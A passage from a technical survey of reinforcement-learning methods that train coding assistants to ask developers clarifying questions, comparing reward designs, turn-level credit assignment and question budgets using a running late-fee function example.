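$$R_{\text{weighted}}(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In `late_fee`, giving the cap test a weight of 3 and every other test a weight of 1 would make the cap count as much as the grace period. Li and colleagues set the weights based on how often three models of different strength passed each test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then reached 40.4 at pass@1 and 55.3 at pass@16, no better than with plain pass rates. They also tried rewarding pass rates for the first 256 steps and only full passes for the remaining 512. The model then reached 40.6 at pass@1 and 57.8 at pass@16, about the same as with full-pass reward throughout.

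Wang and colleagues had more success with weights that change during training. They observed that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in their training collection, the untrained model's programs usually passed more than nine tests out of ten. Easy tests dominate the group average because there are so many of them, and a program can beat the average by passing a few more of them without passing any of the hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore lower a test's weight as more of the group's programs pass it, and divide that weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. In `late_fee`, the three grace-period tests would pass or fail together, so they would share roughly the weight of one test. The cap test would not share its weight, so it would count for more than the other three combined as long as fewer rollouts passed it.

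They added a full-pass reward to this weighted score. The combination reached 40.4% on the Codeforces problems, compared with 31.6% for the full-pass reward alone. The average gain over six test sets was smaller, at 3.1 points. Weighting by difficulty without the correction for similar tests did worse than the full method on every test set. This may partly explain why the weights used by Li and colleagues, which had no such correction, didn't help.

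**Other compromises.** *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests passed before the first failure, divides by the total and squares the result. Squaring makes the last few tests worth more than the first few, but the score also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose the ordinary tests of `late_fee` run first, then the grace period, then the cap. An assistant whose code handles the cap but not the grace period gets 0.36, the same as if it handled neither, because the code fails at the seventh test, before the cap test.

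Mehta and colleagues give partial credit for new behaviour but set the whole reward to zero if the code breaks anything that worked before. They trained a trillion-parameter model this way on 1,700 tasks with detailed specifications, and it improved on all six benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Bench Pro, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. They didn't train a second model with full-pass reward for comparison, so the gains can't be attributed to partial credit. Their base model's failures were also unusually close to success. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's failures in ColBench.

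The same rule would change little in `late_fee`. If the six ordinary tests served only as a condition, the four rewards would be 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 instead of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so both sets produce the same advantages. The condition matters only when a rollout breaks an ordinary case, such as by capping every fee at 5 instead of 50.

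### When a failed test means a missing question

None of these comparisons involved a developer with unstated wishes. What follows is inference from how the rewards work.

In a contest problem, a program that passes 84% of its tests may use an approach that can never pass the others. In `late_fee`, a program that passes 90% is missing one fact, which one more question would supply. Learning another requirement never lowers the pass rate if the assistant codes it correctly. Pass rates should therefore measure progress better when failures come from missing information, and the conflict that Li and colleagues found should be milder. How much milder depends on how many ColBench failures have this cause. GPT-4o's failed programs pass 24% of their tests on average, so many of them must have bigger problems than one missing fact.

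The need for partial credit is probably also greater. A strong model can solve a hard contest problem by thinking for longer, but it can't work out from a one-line request that fees are capped at 50. Suppose a function has five unstated requirements and the assistant independently discovers each of them half the time. Only one rollout in 32 would find all five, so under full-pass reward, 85% of groups of five rollouts would have no successes and give no signal about which questions were useful.

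Pass-rate reward can discourage a useful question. For example, in a group of five rollouts, two ask nothing and get 0.6, two ask about the grace period and get 0.9, and one asks about the cap and gets 0.7. The last rollout is below the average of 0.74, with an advantage of about −0.3, so the update makes the cap question less probable, even though the other four conversations lacked it.

Over many groups this can even out. If the assistant asks about the cap as often in conversations that cover the grace period as in those that don't, the cap question still earns 0.1 on average. But if the assistant tends to ask one question and then submit, pass-rate reward will teach it to ask about the grace period every time. By the time it learns to ask two questions, it may have stopped asking about the cap. Full-pass reward wouldn't have caused this, since the whole group would have scored zero.

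This makes the two-stage reward more interesting for conversations than for contest problems. Rewarding pass rates could first teach the assistant to ask questions, and rewarding only full passes could then push it to ask the ones it still leaves out. The switch would have to happen while the assistant still occasionally asks about the cap, because GRPO can only reinforce a question that appears in at least one sampled conversation.

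## Assigning credit to a question asked many turns earlier

Suppose the assistant asks about the grace period and the cap and gets clear answers to both. It then writes `days_late < 3` instead of `days_late <= 3`, and a hidden test for the third day fails, so the conversation gets a full-pass reward of 0. In another rollout, the assistant asks the same two questions, also asks whether `days_late` is a whole number, and codes everything correctly. GRPO gives every message in a rollout the same advantage. If the second rollout is the only success in its group, the pointless question about whole numbers becomes more probable, and the two good questions in the failed conversation become less probable.

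Such errors cancel out over many rollouts, because a question that makes no difference appears in successes and failures alike. But each rollout needs up to ten replies from a second model. Credit assignment methods try to learn more from each conversation by scoring its messages separately.

Credit assignment methods are meant to estimate the advantage of a single turn, which is the expected final reward after the message minus the expected final reward before it. Suppose the assistant already knows about the grace period and will ask one more question before submitting. It asks about the cap 10% of the time and about whole numbers otherwise. Its code passes every test 80% of the time if it knows both the grace period and the cap, and always fails if it doesn't know the cap.

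| Message | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the cap | 0.08 | 0.80 | +0.72 |
| Question about whole numbers | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Correct code, both rules known | 0.80 | 1 | +0.20 |
| Code with a slip, both rules known | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

If the assistant asks about the cap but then makes a mistake in the code, the two turns have advantages of +0.72 and −0.80. These add up to −0.08, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.08 expected beforehand. A single score for the whole conversation would also be −0.08, but scoring each turn separately rewards the question and penalizes the code. In real training nobody knows these expected rewards, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate them.

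### A critic that sees the reference program

In SWEET-RL, Zhou and colleagues train a second language model, the critic, to score each of the assistant's messages. They give the critic the reference program. The finished assistant works without the critic, so it doesn't need the reference program.

They first recorded 15,000 conversations between an untrained Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated developer. From these they form pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. Let $o_t$ be the transcript before turn $t$, $a_t$ the assistant's message and $c$ the reference program. The critic $A_\psi$ learns by minimising

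$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\psi(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\psi(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

The plus signs mark the better conversation and the minus signs the worse one. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between their scores into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the scale. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for inferring the strength of competitors from who beat whom. Here a conversation's strength is the sum of its turn scores.

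The scores can be added up because turn advantages sum to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. That expected reward is the same for two conversations about the same task, so it doesn't affect their comparison. The derivation assumes that the same message always gets the same reply, but a simulated developer is less consistent. In one published example, the task is to write a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe, and the reference program requires an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25. The developer gave the figure of 25% when the untrained assistant asked how the ratio was defined, but repeatedly said it wasn't sure when the trained assistant asked a similar question. The trained assistant then submitted code that didn't check the ratio. In training, the critic can attribute the effect of such unhelpful replies only to the assistant's messages.

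Many critics have an extra output layer that produces a number. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate the score from the probabilities that a language model already produces:

$$A_\psi(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\psi(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_0(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

The formula compares the critic's probability $\pi_\psi$ for each of the message's $L$ tokens with that of a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_0$. A positive score means training has made the critic more likely to produce this message. Dividing by $L$ prevents long messages from getting extreme scores just because they have more tokens.

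The loss compares only whole conversations, so a single pair tends to raise the score of every message in the better one, useful or not. The critic can still learn to distinguish useful messages from useless ones because it scores thousands of conversations with the same parameters. For example, questions about whole numbers appear in both good and bad conversations, so some pairs push their scores up and others push them down. The reference program also lets the critic connect a question to something the function does, such as the `min(..., 50)` in `late_fee`.

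Once the critic is ready, the assistant's training begins. At each turn, the assistant samples 16 candidate messages from the same transcript, and the critic ranks them. One candidate drawn at random from the top eight becomes the preferred message $a^+$, and one from the bottom eight becomes the rejected message $a^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from such pairs, then minimises

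$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta' \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a^+ \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid o_t)} - \beta' \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a^- \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid o_t)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it. This is the standard form of the loss, because the version printed in *SWEET-RL* divides one logarithm by another, which looks like a misprint. The loss falls as the assistant shifts probability from the rejected message to the preferred one. This stage needs no new developer replies or test runs, so the hidden tests influence the assistant only through the critic.

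The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on ColBench's 1,000 test tasks. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its own successful conversations. Multi-turn DPO trains it on pairs of whole conversations, without a critic.

| Training | Tasks fully solved (%) | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 34.2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2 | 40.9 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| SWEET-RL, full method | 40.4 | 56.8 |
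| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference program | 31.2 | 44.0 |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a numerical output layer | 36.2 | 45.3 |
| SWEET-RL, scores not divided by length | 3.6 | 4.2 |

With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a score near 40% is about 1.5 points, so SWEET-RL's six-point lead over multi-turn DPO is unlikely to come from the choice of test tasks. The critic without access to the reference program did no better than no critic at all, so scoring each turn separately helps only if the critic has information the assistant lacks. Without division by length, the assistant's messages kept getting shorter, and it ended up solving almost no tasks.

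Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-70B on the same conversations, which the smaller model had produced. Its success rate rose from 35.0% to 41.8% with multi-turn DPO and to 45.6% with SWEET-RL. Rejection fine-tuning lowered it to 31.9%, probably because it made the larger model imitate the smaller one. Much stronger models have appeared since these March 2025 results, so the differences between the methods matter more than the absolute scores. The critic also needs a fair amount of data, as multi-turn DPO still outperformed SWEET-RL with 3,000 training samples.

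To compare critics directly, Zhou and colleagues let each one choose among several candidate messages at every turn, without changing the assistant. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B acting as a judge helped only a little, even with access to the reference program, because message length and format easily swayed its choices. A critic trained to predict the probability of success assigned 97% to a confusingly worded message in only the second of ten rounds. SWEET-RL's critic preferred a message that established whether the returned list could contain duplicates, a detail the task depended on.

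### One reference program among many correct ones

Many programs can pass the same hidden tests, and a critic that sees only one of them may favour that one. For `late_fee`, a critic shown `min(fee, 50)` might score it above an equivalent `if fee > 50`, because language models tend to assign a higher probability to text already in their context.

This bias should affect code more than questions. "Is there an upper limit?" is a good question no matter how the reference program implements the limit. In ColBench, the reference program also defines what the developer wants, so the critic is right to favour code that behaves like it, but favouring code for similar wording or structure is harmful.

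Lucky guesses are harder to deal with. Suppose one of the 16 candidates skips the question and submits code with a cap of 50. The critic has access to the correct cap, which is 50, so it may rank this candidate above one that asks, even though nothing in the transcript specified the number. Zhou and colleagues partly address this problem by proving that if the critic's scores are the true advantages, policy-gradient updates based on them are correct on average over all the reference programs that fit the transcript. A guess of 50 scores well when the cap is 50 but badly when it is 80 or there is no cap, so asking scores higher on average.

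In practice, this averaging has to happen across different tasks, because ColBench has only one reference program for each request. The result also assumes a perfect critic, but the actual critic learns its scores from limited data. Finally, the result applies to policy gradients, while SWEET-RL trains the assistant with DPO, which uses only the order of the candidates.

In the ablation, showing the critic the reference program raised the success rate from 31.2% to 40.4%, even though the hidden tests don't reward resemblance to that program. The benefit of showing it must therefore outweigh any harm from the critic favoring programs that look like it. To measure this bias, one could write several correct programs for each task and check whether the critic's score falls as they look less like the reference program. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test.

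### Playing the conversation forward

Another way to estimate a message's value is to continue the conversation from that point and see how the code turns out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, do this with a simulated user. They define the value of a message as

$$\text{MR}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[R^*(o_t, a_t, f)\big]$$

where $f$ is a sampled continuation and $R^*$ is a reward for the whole conversation, including the continuation. MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". They estimate it by averaging over three continuations, each at most two turns long. The assistant then learns from these values, either through DPO on high- and low-scoring messages or through PPO.

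In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response is code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user needs. A reward based only on the immediate result gives both zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward is based on continuations of the conversation, the question scores much higher because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

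For coding, the tests provide only part of $R^*$. Wu and colleagues score the final code by its pass rate on tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems. They then subtract 0.0005 for every token in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1, and add a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges how interactive the assistant was.

The published results suggest that the tests may have contributed least to the improvement. With online DPO, the pass rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, a gain of 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its interactivity score rose by 0.30, and its conversations became about 280 tokens shorter, which would reduce the length penalty by 0.14. If the training reward changed by the same amounts, more than 90% of the improvement came from making conversations more interactive and shorter. PPO reached the highest pass rate, 14.0%, while the untrained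 model reached 11.0% with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. Wu and colleagues compared forward sampling with immediate rewards on document editing but not on coding, so their coding results don't show how much forward sampling helped.

The short continuations can also miss the value of questions whose answers matter only much later. In a ten-round conversation, the answer to a question in round two may not matter until the assistant writes code in round eight. A continuation that stops in round four may contain no code to test. Longer continuations would solve this but would need many more replies from the simulated user. An estimate from three samples is also rough, with a standard error of about 0.29 if success and failure are equally likely. That is precise enough to distinguish the question about the cap from the one about whole numbers in the table above, but not two fairly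 good questions from each other.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, reduce the cost by replaying only a few decisions. Their coding agents work on repository issues without a simulated developer. From each finished rollout $\tau$, they select up to four steps at which the model was uncertain, with a preference for steps that change files. They restore the repository to its state before the step, sample a different action and let the agent continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is

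$$\hat{A}_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde{\tau}_t)$$

where $\tilde{\tau}_t$ is the replay. All other steps keep an advantage based on the whole rollout. Qwen3-14B trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for GRPO given the same hardware and the same amount of time. The replays were therefore worth their cost. Since the credit comes entirely from test results, a correct program that looks nothing like the reference program gets full marks.

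The same idea could work for conversations with a simulated developer, where restoring an earlier state only requires copying the transcript. But the scores would probably be noisier. Li, Wang and colleagues filtered out training tasks that behaved inconsistently when rerun, whereas a simulated developer can answer the same question differently each time. Coding slips add more noise. With a full-pass reward and a single replay, the advantage can only be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the original conversation includes the useless question about whole numbers and succeeds, while the replay replaces it with something equally useless and fails because of a coding slip. The whole-number question then gets an advantage of 1. More replays would reduce this noise, but each one requires generating new replies.

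### Measuring what an answer changes

InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, avoids the extra replies. It scores a question by how much the developer's answer changes the probability of the assistant's next message. Let $h_t$ be the transcript up to and including the question, $u_t$ the developer's answer, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ the tokens of the assistant's next message. The question earns

$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\log \pi_\phi(y_k \mid h_t, u_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\phi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big)$$

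where $\varnothing$ stands for the placeholder text "No information found." The assistant doesn't write a new message for the comparison. The model only calculates the probability of the existing message twice, once with the real answer in the transcript and once with the placeholder. This increased training time by a factor of about 1.63 on average.

Suppose the assistant asks about the cap and then writes 45 tokens of code. The token `50` has a probability of 0.9 when the answer is in the transcript and 0.01 when the placeholder replaces it. The difference in log-probability is 4.5, so if no other token changes, the question gets a credit of 4.5/45 = 0.1. A question about whole numbers gets almost no credit, because the code would be the same without the answer. If the function were three times as long, the question about the cap would get only a third as much credit, even though its answer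 would be just as necessary to the program.

The formula measures an answer's effect only on the assistant's next message, which limits its use for questions asked many turns earlier. In the first `late_fee` conversation, the assistant asked about the grace period, then about whole numbers, and then wrote the code. The answer about the grace period barely changes how the assistant asks about whole numbers, so the useful question gets almost no credit. If the assistant had asked the two questions in the opposite order, the grace-period question would have received credit for its effect on the code. Credit for answers that the assistant uses later still has to come from the final reward. The formula also gives credit for any influence, even when the answer leads the assistant to write the wrong code.

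**Blending the two signals.** Kong and colleagues normalise the final rewards and the information scores separately within each group. They then add them up for each token:

$$\hat{A} = A^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, g\, A^{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \sigma(-s/T)$$

Here $A^{\text{ext}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $A^{\text{info}}$ is the normalised information score of the turn, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the final rewards in the group. The gate $g$ gives the information score more weight when the final rewards are similar. When all the final rewards in a group are equal, $A^{\text{ext}}$ is zero and the information score provides the whole training signal.

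With Kong and colleagues' settings for ColBench ($T = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.3$), the gate never gets close to zero, although they describe it as approaching zero when the final rewards differ clearly. It equals 0.5 when all rewards are the same and about 0.27 when two of five rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The information score therefore keeps about half of its maximum weight when the tests separate the rollouts well.

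On ColBench, Qwen2.5-7B reached a success rate of 42.6% with InfoPO and 35.2% with the best of three other reinforcement learning methods. Qwen3-4B reached 43.9%, compared with 36.1%. The information score can't replace the tests. When Kong and colleagues removed the final reward, Qwen3-4B reached only 28.5%, though still well above its 15.3% before training.

With a fixed weight in place of the gate, the two models reached 36.8% and 37.2%, barely better than the other methods. The drop may have come from removing the gate, or from a larger weight on the information score alone. If the fixed weight was simply $\beta$, that score counted two to four times as much as in the full method. A run with a smaller fixed weight would distinguish between these explanations.

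These numbers don't show that InfoPO is better than SWEET-RL, which solved 40.4% of the tasks, because Kong and colleagues started from different models, used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated developer and sampled new conversations during training. They also didn't include SWEET-RL in their comparison.

They used the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench to check whether useful turns get higher scores. Actions they classed as good averaged 0.380, and meaningless ones averaged 0.017. However, the "meaningless" actions were mostly empty, invalid or repeated. By these rules, a first question about whole numbers would count as good. In another check, 58.8% of the highest-scoring turns asked for specific information the task needed, and 12.4% were generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?" Without the gate, the two shares were almost equal, at 32.3% and 31.2%.

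Kong and colleagues also prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. If the user has one of $M$ equally likely intents and the assistant must identify it with an error rate of at most $\delta$, the answers must contribute at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

to the assistant's messages, where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. In `late_fee`, the three hidden requirements allow eight combinations, so an assistant that never errs needs $\log 8$, or three bits, one for each requirement. To pass the hidden tests it needs only two, because no test checks requirement C. The theorem measures information against an average over all possible answers. The training reward uses a placeholder and divides by the length of the message, so it tracks this quantity only loosely.

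**Progress towards the final answer.** Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid the one-message limit by measuring progress towards the final answer. They train agents that search the web for an answer the trainer already knows. After each search step $k$, a frozen language model calculates $\bar{\ell}_k$, the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens given everything the agent has found so far. The value of that point in the search is

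$$V_k = \log \frac{-\bar{\ell}_0 + \epsilon}{-\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In the simplest version, a step earns the change in $V$. Halving the remaining gap earns $\log 2$ at any point in the search, and steps that find nothing new earn nothing. The full method spreads credit over several steps and adds the final reward. With it, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions.

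In a coding conversation, the reference program could take the place of the known answer. The question about the grace period would then earn credit immediately, even if the code came five turns later. So would a question about negative balances, because the reference program has a condition for them, even though the hidden tests don't check them.

The objection about a single reference program would apply even more directly here, because this score measures the probability of one exact text. A search question usually has one short answer, but a program can be written in many ways. Tao and colleagues use the score only for search steps and leave the final answer to the outcome reward. If a coding version did the same, the reference program would affect the credit for questions, but only the tests would determine the reward for the code.

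Two other recent methods are harder to apply to conversations because they rely on different rollouts reaching the same state. GiGPO, which *VETTA* (2026) uses as a baseline, compares actions taken in the same environment state. GraphGPO, a baseline in *SWE-MILE* (2026), merges rollouts into a graph and gives each action credit for shortening the path to a successful state. Rollouts do reach the same state in games, but free-form conversations almost never produce the same transcript twice.

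A simulated user can also supply turn rewards. In the emotional-support conversations of *EIBench* (2026), the simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply and uses the changes as rewards. A simulated developer could similarly track which requirements it has revealed, but an assistant could then earn credit for asking about the cap and still leave it out of the code. The hidden tests would therefore have to remain part of the reward.

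*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026) adds a training signal for predicting the user's reply. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, work on a draft or submit its latest draft. When it works on a draft, it predicts how the user will respond and revises the draft privately until it expects the user to be satisfied or reaches a limit on revisions. Training combines GRPO with a second loss that raises the probability the assistant assigns to the simulated user's actual reply. For drafts the user never saw, the simulator supplies the reply it would have given.

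A reply provides a training target for each of its tokens, whereas the final reward is one number for the whole conversation. Zeng and colleagues limit the gradient from predictions to half the size of GRPO's so that it doesn't dominate. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks including BigCodeBench and scored it by the fraction of unit tests passed. Its coding score was 4.4% higher than the best baseline's. Training on predictions improved the task score in every comparison they ran.

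But the assistant makes predictions only about drafts, so the second loss has no target on turns where it asks a question. The extra signal teaches the assistant to anticipate objections to its code, while a question asked early in the conversation still gets its credit from the single reward at the end.

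## What the assistant learns to ask

Asking a question makes sense when the answer should improve the final program by more than the question costs. Let $V(h)$ be the final reward the assistant can expect if it carries on from transcript $h$ without asking question $q$. Let $V(h, q, u)$ be the reward it can expect after asking $q$ and getting the answer $u$. The question pays when

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[V(h, q, u)\big] - V(h) > c$$

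where $c$ is the cost of one question, in the same units as the reward. The left-hand side is the value of the question. It is above zero only if the developer knows the answer, the assistant wouldn't have guessed it anyway, and the code then changes in a way that a hidden test detects.

If the tests provide the whole reward, $c$ is zero. Suppose the assistant codes correctly and never guesses. Under pass-rate reward, asking about the grace period in `late_fee` then raises the expected reward by 0.3, and asking about the cap raises it by 0.1. If the assistant would guess the three-day grace period a third of the time, the gain from asking about it drops to 0.2. Asking about whole numbers doesn't change the reward unless the assistant runs out of rounds. Training should therefore encourage the first two questions without discouraging the third.

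A penalty for each question would discourage asking, but the right size depends on the reward. With a penalty of 0.2 under pass-rate reward, asking about the grace period still produces a net gain, but asking about the cap lowers the net reward by 0.1, so the assistant learns not to ask about the cap. Under full-pass reward, the two answers together add 1 to the reward and the penalties total 0.4, so the assistant learns to ask both questions.

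GRPO complicates this further because it rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all five rollouts fail under full-pass reward after asking 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 questions, and each question reduces the reward by 0.01. Their rewards then differ only by this penalty. After division by the standard deviation, the rollout with no questions has an advantage of about +1.4 and the one with three has about −1.6. Early in training, when most groups contain no success, even a tiny penalty can teach the assistant to stop asking questions.

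Some systems apply a similar rule without training. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. The method uses semantic checks and the results of running code to find the choices that matter, and it uses the conversation so far to decide which of them still need the user's input. A question about negative balances meets this standard, even though no hidden test checks the answer.

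### Tests as the only reward

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) is the closest to a direct test of the rule. Rajput and Vogelstein trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEvalComm, a version of HumanEval whose problem descriptions are ambiguous, contradictory or cut off. GPT-4o-mini played the developer and had the full description. The only reward was the fraction of hidden test assertions that the final code passed.

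They also gave the assistant a budget $d$, the average number of questions it may ask per task. After each batch of conversations, a multiplier $\lambda$ moves according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\bar q - d)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average number of questions in the batch, and $\lambda$ can't fall below zero. The training update subtracts $\lambda$ times the advantage computed from question counts. In effect $\lambda$ is a price that rises while the assistant overspends and falls once it stays within budget. GPT-4o-mini counts the separate requests in each message, so packing three questions into one message costs as much as sending three.

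The table shows results on 417 test problems, with two training runs for each budget.

| Budget | Questions per task | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0 |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3 and 71.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8 and 76.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.07 and 0.86 | 76.4 and 77.8 |

In both runs with a budget of 0.75, the assistant asked fewer questions than the untrained model and passed more tests. Between the 0.5 and 0.75 budgets, each additional question added roughly 0.18 to the average reward. Between 0.75 and 1.0, it added about 0.08. These estimates are rough, because two runs with the same budget can differ by more than three points, but they suggest that a penalty of 0.1 per question would have given the assistant little reason to go much beyond the 0.75 budget.

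Budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 questions brought no further gain, and the penalty for asking stayed at about zero throughout. Rajput and Vogelstein treat these runs as an approximate control without a budget. The runs also show that the assistant didn't keep asking more questions when there was almost no penalty. The penalty rises whenever a batch goes over budget, so the assistant can't have averaged much more than 1.5 questions at any point.

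That is weaker evidence than it looks, because training lasted only 80 rounds of 32 conversations and penalized moving far from the original model. More importantly, the update skips the tokens that choose between asking and answering. It directly changes the wording of questions and code, but it changes the decision to ask only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both the wording and the decision.

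The content of the questions changed as the rule predicts. One damaged description breaks off after "You need to return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, learned that the description didn't cover this, and submitted only `0`. A trained model asked what the task was, learned that each number has to be rounded up before squaring, and passed every test. Nearly all the tests depend on the rounding, and hardly any on the empty list. Models with a binding budget also asked more often about descriptions with two or three defects than about those with one.

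Some of the improvement has little to do with asking, though. Rajput and Vogelstein illustrate the benefit of fewer questions with a function for the area of a triangle. The untrained model asks whether "high" means height and is told that it does. Its formula is right, but it fails every test because it submits the expression `0.5 * a * h` instead of a function. With a budget of 1.0, the score also rose in conversations with no questions, from 73.7% to 81.1%, although the two models may have skipped questions on different tasks. In conversations where both models asked exactly one question, training with the 0.75 budget added 7.1 points. The number of questions can't explain that gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better questions from that of better code.

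### Conversations that get shorter

Kong and colleagues found that assistants trained with InfoPO at first took more turns as training progressed, both on ColBench and on UserGym, a set of eight interactive environments, while each message got shorter. Later they settled into a more efficient pattern. Assistants trained with baselines such as UserRL shortened both the conversation and their messages from the start, and often committed to an answer before they had the information they needed.

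InfoPO can also shorten conversations. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, where the untrained model's conversations were full of redundant turns, it reduced both the number of turns and the length of messages from the beginning of training.

With the UserRL baseline, Qwen2.5-7B went from solving 14.0% of the ColBench tasks to 32.7% while its conversations got shorter. These results don't explain why it didn't also learn to ask more questions.

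One candidate is a hidden price. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, score a conversation of $T$ turns as

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the reward in turn $j$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They chose this score to favour early progress, and Kong and colleagues used the same setting for their baseline. On ColBench the only reward arrives at the end, so with this formula the whole score becomes $\gamma^{T-1}$ times the test result. Every extra turn then costs something. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a question that raises the chance of success from 50% to 54% no longer pays, because 0.9 × 0.54 is less than 0.5.

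GRPO can magnify the discount, just as it magnifies a penalty. Suppose five rollouts all pass every test, in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 turns. Without a discount, the model learns nothing from the group. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortest rollout gets an advantage of about +1.4 and the longest about −1.6. On tasks it has already mastered, the assistant can then learn only to finish sooner, and it may do the same on tasks where the questions matter.

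But the discount can't be the full explanation. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, models trained with it did not stop earlier. Their 8-billion-parameter model earned its last reward after 6.6 turns on average, compared with 6.2 for the version that summed the rewards without a discount. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.1 and 5.4. Most of the environments in these experiments reward progress along the way, which gives the assistant a reason to continue that it doesn't have in ColBench.

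Kong and colleagues also left out a warm-up that Qian and colleagues call critical, in which models first learn to imitate recorded conversations with GPT-4o playing both the assistant and the user. Qian and colleagues found that models that skipped this step stopped improving early. Kong and colleagues skipped it for every method, including UserRL, to see which strategies reinforcement learning would discover by itself. This was even-handed, but it meant UserRL ran without a step its developers consider essential.

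The assistant's coding ability probably matters too, because an answer helps only as far as the assistant can use it. If a model turns complete information into a passing program 20% of the time, the last missing answer adds at most 0.2 to the expected full-pass reward. The same answer adds more as the model's coding improves, but by then the model may ask for it too rarely for GRPO to reinforce the question. Full-pass reward makes this worse, because the groups that contain successes early in training come mainly from easy tasks, where asking helps least. InfoPO's separate score for informative answers could keep the model asking until its coding improves, which would fit InfoPO's pattern of exploring first and consolidating later.

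Kong and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. Running their baseline on ColBench without the discount would be the simplest way to start.

### Conversations that fill up with questions

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* reports the opposite trend. Its method, PPP, adds together rewards for doing the task, sparing the user effort, and following the user's preferences. On software problems, the task reward comes from locating the right functions, so the training did not use hidden tests.

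The simulated user rates how much effort each question takes to answer. A question takes low effort if the full issue contains the answer. It takes medium effort if the issue doesn't and the user has to say "I don't know", and high effort if the user would have to read code or documentation to answer. The effort reward adds 0.05 if all questions take low effort. Otherwise, it subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preferences concern the form of the interaction, such as one question at a time, multiple-choice questions only, or no questions at all. Following them fully earns another 0.05, and breaking them incurs a penalty that depends on the preference.

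The table shows an ablation, in which the researchers trained the same 36-billion-parameter model with different combinations of rewards and tested it on vague requests. The task score is an F1 score, which combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that are listed. Proactivity is the percentage of conversations that required only low effort, and personalisation is the percentage that followed the user's preference.

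| Rewards in training | Task score | Proactivity | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Training with the task reward alone produced the best task score, but it left proactivity unchanged and lowered personalisation by almost 12 points. Adding the other two rewards lowered the task score by half a point and raised proactivity and personalisation by more than 30 points each.

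The proactivity score combines two failures. A conversation counts as high-effort if the assistant asks something hard or if it gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything. We therefore can't tell from the 42.45 alone whether the assistant asked too much or too little. The question counts are more informative. The researchers counted both the total questions and the good ones in preliminary runs to choose the size of the bonus and penalties.

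| Effort reward | Questions per conversation | Good questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
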